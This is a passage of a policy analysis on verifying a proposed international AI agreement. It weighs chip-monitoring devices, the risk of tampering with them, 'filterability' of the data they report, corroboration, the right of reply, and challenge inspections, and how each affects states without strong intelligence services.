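Scher and colleagues expect that other states with significant power or particular influence over AI development may join the Council. Their joining would bring more intelligence services into the decision. But if the consensus rule stayed, it would also give more governments a veto, making a third state's tip easier to block.

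### Designs that rely less on intelligence

An inspectorate needs fewer tips from states if it can gather most of its evidence itself. The proposals from Baker and colleagues and from Harack and colleagues at Oxford are meant to make this possible for declared data centres, mainly with equipment that monitors the chips.

Inspectors can check the number of declared chips against sales records, but checking what the owner says the chips are computing is harder. Security features inside a chip could produce a signed record of its work. Alternatively, a separate device on the cables between chips could record a digital fingerprint of the data passing through. The owner would later reveal a small part of the computation inside a secure room, and trusted computers would repeat it. If the results matched the fingerprint, inspectors would have good evidence that the owner had described that part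 truthfully. Inspectors could pick the parts at random, so that the owner could not limit the check to parts it had described truthfully.

Such a system would narrow the gap between states considerably, because a country with no spies could receive the same result as one that had hacked the developer. But these methods still need years of development, and Baker and colleagues have not shown them working at the scale of a large data centre. Both proposals also need a way to detect chips outside the declared sites. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that verification features on chips could fail if nobody knows where the chips are. For example, an owner could choose not to install the software update that turns the features on.

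In 2023 OpenAI's leaders argued that the most powerful AI projects might eventually need an international authority like the IAEA to inspect systems and require audits. A board like the IAEA's, with dozens of members and majority voting, would give Brazil's tip a better chance than a two-member Council.

The IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, while the countries with the best intelligence already have them. By contrast, an AI agency's most important sites would be in the United States and China, so it would have to inspect the governments that supplied most of its intelligence, much of its money and many of its qualified staff. Those governments would have more reason to restrict it than they have ever had to restrict the IAEA's work in Iran.

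### Who builds the monitoring equipment?

Monitoring equipment has to satisfy both the data centre's owner, who needs to know that it does not copy the model or send secrets abroad, and the inspectors, who need to know that the owner cannot make it report false results. Chinese officials would worry that a device built by an American company contained a hidden transmitter, and Americans would worry just as much about a device built by a Chinese company.

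If Gellman's account of the antennas hidden in UNSCOM's relay stations is correct, this fear is reasonable. An altered circuit in a modern chip would be far smaller than an antenna.

One answer is to build more devices than needed and let each side pick some at random to take home and dismantle. If a cheat had altered one device in ten, a side that dismantled 20 would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one altered device, assuming its engineers could recognise the alteration. The dismantled devices would not go back into service, because the other side could no longer trust them.

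That assumption would exclude most countries. To check a chip properly, engineers may have to remove its layers and compare the circuits with the design, which takes specialised laboratories. The United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and a few others have the expertise. A state without it would have to trust an ally's laboratory or the inspectorate's. Using monitoring devices instead of spies could therefore still leave such states dependent on others, though less so, because several rival states could examine the same type of device. A small state might reasonably trust one that both American and Chinese engineers had approved.

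Nvidia and Huawei know their own chip designs much better than any inspector does. If verification relied on security features inside the chips, each government would have to trust features designed by a company in the rival's jurisdiction. An external device would avoid some of this problem, because the parties could agree on a simple design and publish it. Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, and develop tamper-resistant mechanisms later. This is slower and more intrusive, but it could start with the chips already in use, without waiting for a new generation of hardware.

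### Can better monitoring mean better spying?

Daley argues that better equipment might make an agreement harder to reach. He imagines a US–Chinese agreement under which both sides declare large training runs in advance and a jointly governed secretariat checks records of chip use. Those records could also reveal much that the agreement does not cover. Reports on when chips were busy might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps in the reports might show how reliable the country's computers are. An analyst who combined the records with satellite images and data on hiring and purchases might work out when the next model was due.

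AI makes such inferences easier, and it will probably improve. A government sharing harmless-looking data today has to consider what a rival's systems might extract from it in five years, so it may share less. The other side is then less sure about compliance and asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can point to the remaining uncertainty and demand stricter checks, which makes the problem worse. Daley concludes that a technically better monitor can reduce the chances of an agreement.

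This argument also matters to states outside the rivalry. A government learns more from a compliance record if it can combine the record with intercepts and satellite images. Even if an inspectorate gave every state the same data, the strongest intelligence services would learn the most, and some of what they learned could help them compete with the state that supplied the data.

Daley's remedy is a requirement he calls "filterability". Monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, and the inspected state should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore anything else they saw would not be enough. For example, a device might report only whether a training run stayed below the limit, not when or why it was run. Inspectors could still learn more by asking repeatedly, so Daley wants researchers to test what repeated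 questions would disclose.

He does not claim that anyone has achieved this. Recent research has reduced unnecessary disclosure in six narrow verification tasks, but he thinks no one has shown that a whole system could withstand a determined state. Filtering the inspectorate's data also cannot prevent an intelligence agency from learning the same secrets elsewhere.

The draft superintelligence agreement would not meet this standard. Inspectors' access to sensitive training data would be supervised and logged, and they could not remove any data. But the inspectorate could examine all the code and ask for copies of the model, including the finished one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan risks leaking sensitive information, but they accept this risk because they consider unrestricted development much more dangerous.

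Daley argues from history and reasoning, without measurements of how quickly each round of monitoring would increase the fear of spying. The cycle may also stop early. Under START I, Washington and Moscow exchanged tapes of missile tests that revealed a lot about their weapons, because both thought the exchange worthwhile. But they were comparing missiles they already had in large numbers. If an AI developer's lead could become permanent, as Daley thinks possible, the leading state would have much less reason to share anything.

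### What could make the evidence more equal?

The simplest safeguard is to require corroboration before the inspectorate accuses a state. This would protect states from forged documents like the Niger letters. The requirement should apply to findings rather than visits, because inspectors often obtain corroboration by visiting.

If the inspectorate could act only on intelligence it had corroborated, it would have to set aside some correct accusations. A hidden enrichment plant may leave uranium dust for years, but a computer that has trained a model leaves no comparable residue. Its owner can also erase the training logs, so stolen copies might be the only evidence. Governments with strong cyber services would resist a rule that kept the inspectorate from acting on their best intelligence, and anyone who thought a single missed violation could be catastrophic might resist it too. A possible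 compromise is to allow temporary measures on weaker evidence, such as sealing the site or suspending new chip deliveries, but to require corroboration for a formal finding of non-compliance.

A right of reply would let an accused state see the case against it and answer before the inspectorate reached a conclusion. The state might have an innocent explanation, as Iraq did for its aluminium tubes. But a right of reply could also give the state time to remove evidence. Workers could clear 5,000 chips from a warehouse within days, leaving only an unusually large power supply and cooling system. The inspectorate could reduce this risk by securing the building and copying its records before presenting its case.

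The governments that supplied the tips would be the main opponents of a fuller right of reply. If they had to show a copied log to the accused state, its engineers could find and close the entry point used to copy it. These governments would probably accept sharing a summary, which would protect the source but leave the accused answering a vaguer charge. Iran has complained about being put in this position. States that expect to be accused would support a fuller right of reply, including some that intended to misuse it.

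Giving every party the same findings would help countries such as Brazil most directly. Sharing the underlying data too, as the test-ban network does, would be harder, because training code could help another country build a competing model. AI companies would resist sharing it for that reason. The United States and China probably would too, since the draft gives them information that other parties have no equal right to receive.

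Filterability could make this remedy much less risky. If a device reported only that a data centre had stayed within its limits, the inspectorate could send the report to every party while revealing little else. Daley presents the requirement as protection for the inspected state, but it would also help countries that would otherwise see no data. They would still have to trust whoever had checked the device.

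An independent analysis staff would let the inspectorate judge tips without asking the supplier to explain them. It would need satellite analysts, chip engineers and people who can read training code, and it would have to compete with AI companies for many of them. UNMOVIC's rules on staffing and one-way intelligence sharing would be a reasonable start. Under the draft agreement, the Council could still weaken the staff by cutting its budget or recalling the Director-General. A fixed budget paid by all parties would make this harder, though poorer members might object to the cost.

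The strongest opposition to such a staff would come from governments that didn't want a second opinion. The United States objected to France's proposed satellite agency for this reason, and an American or Chinese government could raise the same objection if the analysts found its evidence against a rival weak. But if the analysts agreed with the accusation, that government's allies might find it easier to support.

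The last remedy is to let any party request an inspection that the suspected state cannot block. Under a rule like the one in the chemical weapons treaty, inspectors would go to the warehouse unless most members of a larger council objected. This would help Brazil more than any of the other changes, because acting on its tip would no longer require either great power's approval.

It would also invite abuse. A government could request inspections to harass a rival, or to get its own nationals into a competitor's data centre. The parties could limit the number of requests, require some evidence with each, and exclude the requesting state's nationals from the inspection team, but inspectors might still see something valuable. China insisted on a high voting threshold for test-ban inspections partly because it feared such misuse, and the United States would have more secrets to protect under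 an AI treaty than it had under the test ban. Both would probably resist giving up their vetoes. They might accept open requests more readily for small undeclared sites than for their leading developers' data centres, where an inspector could learn the most.
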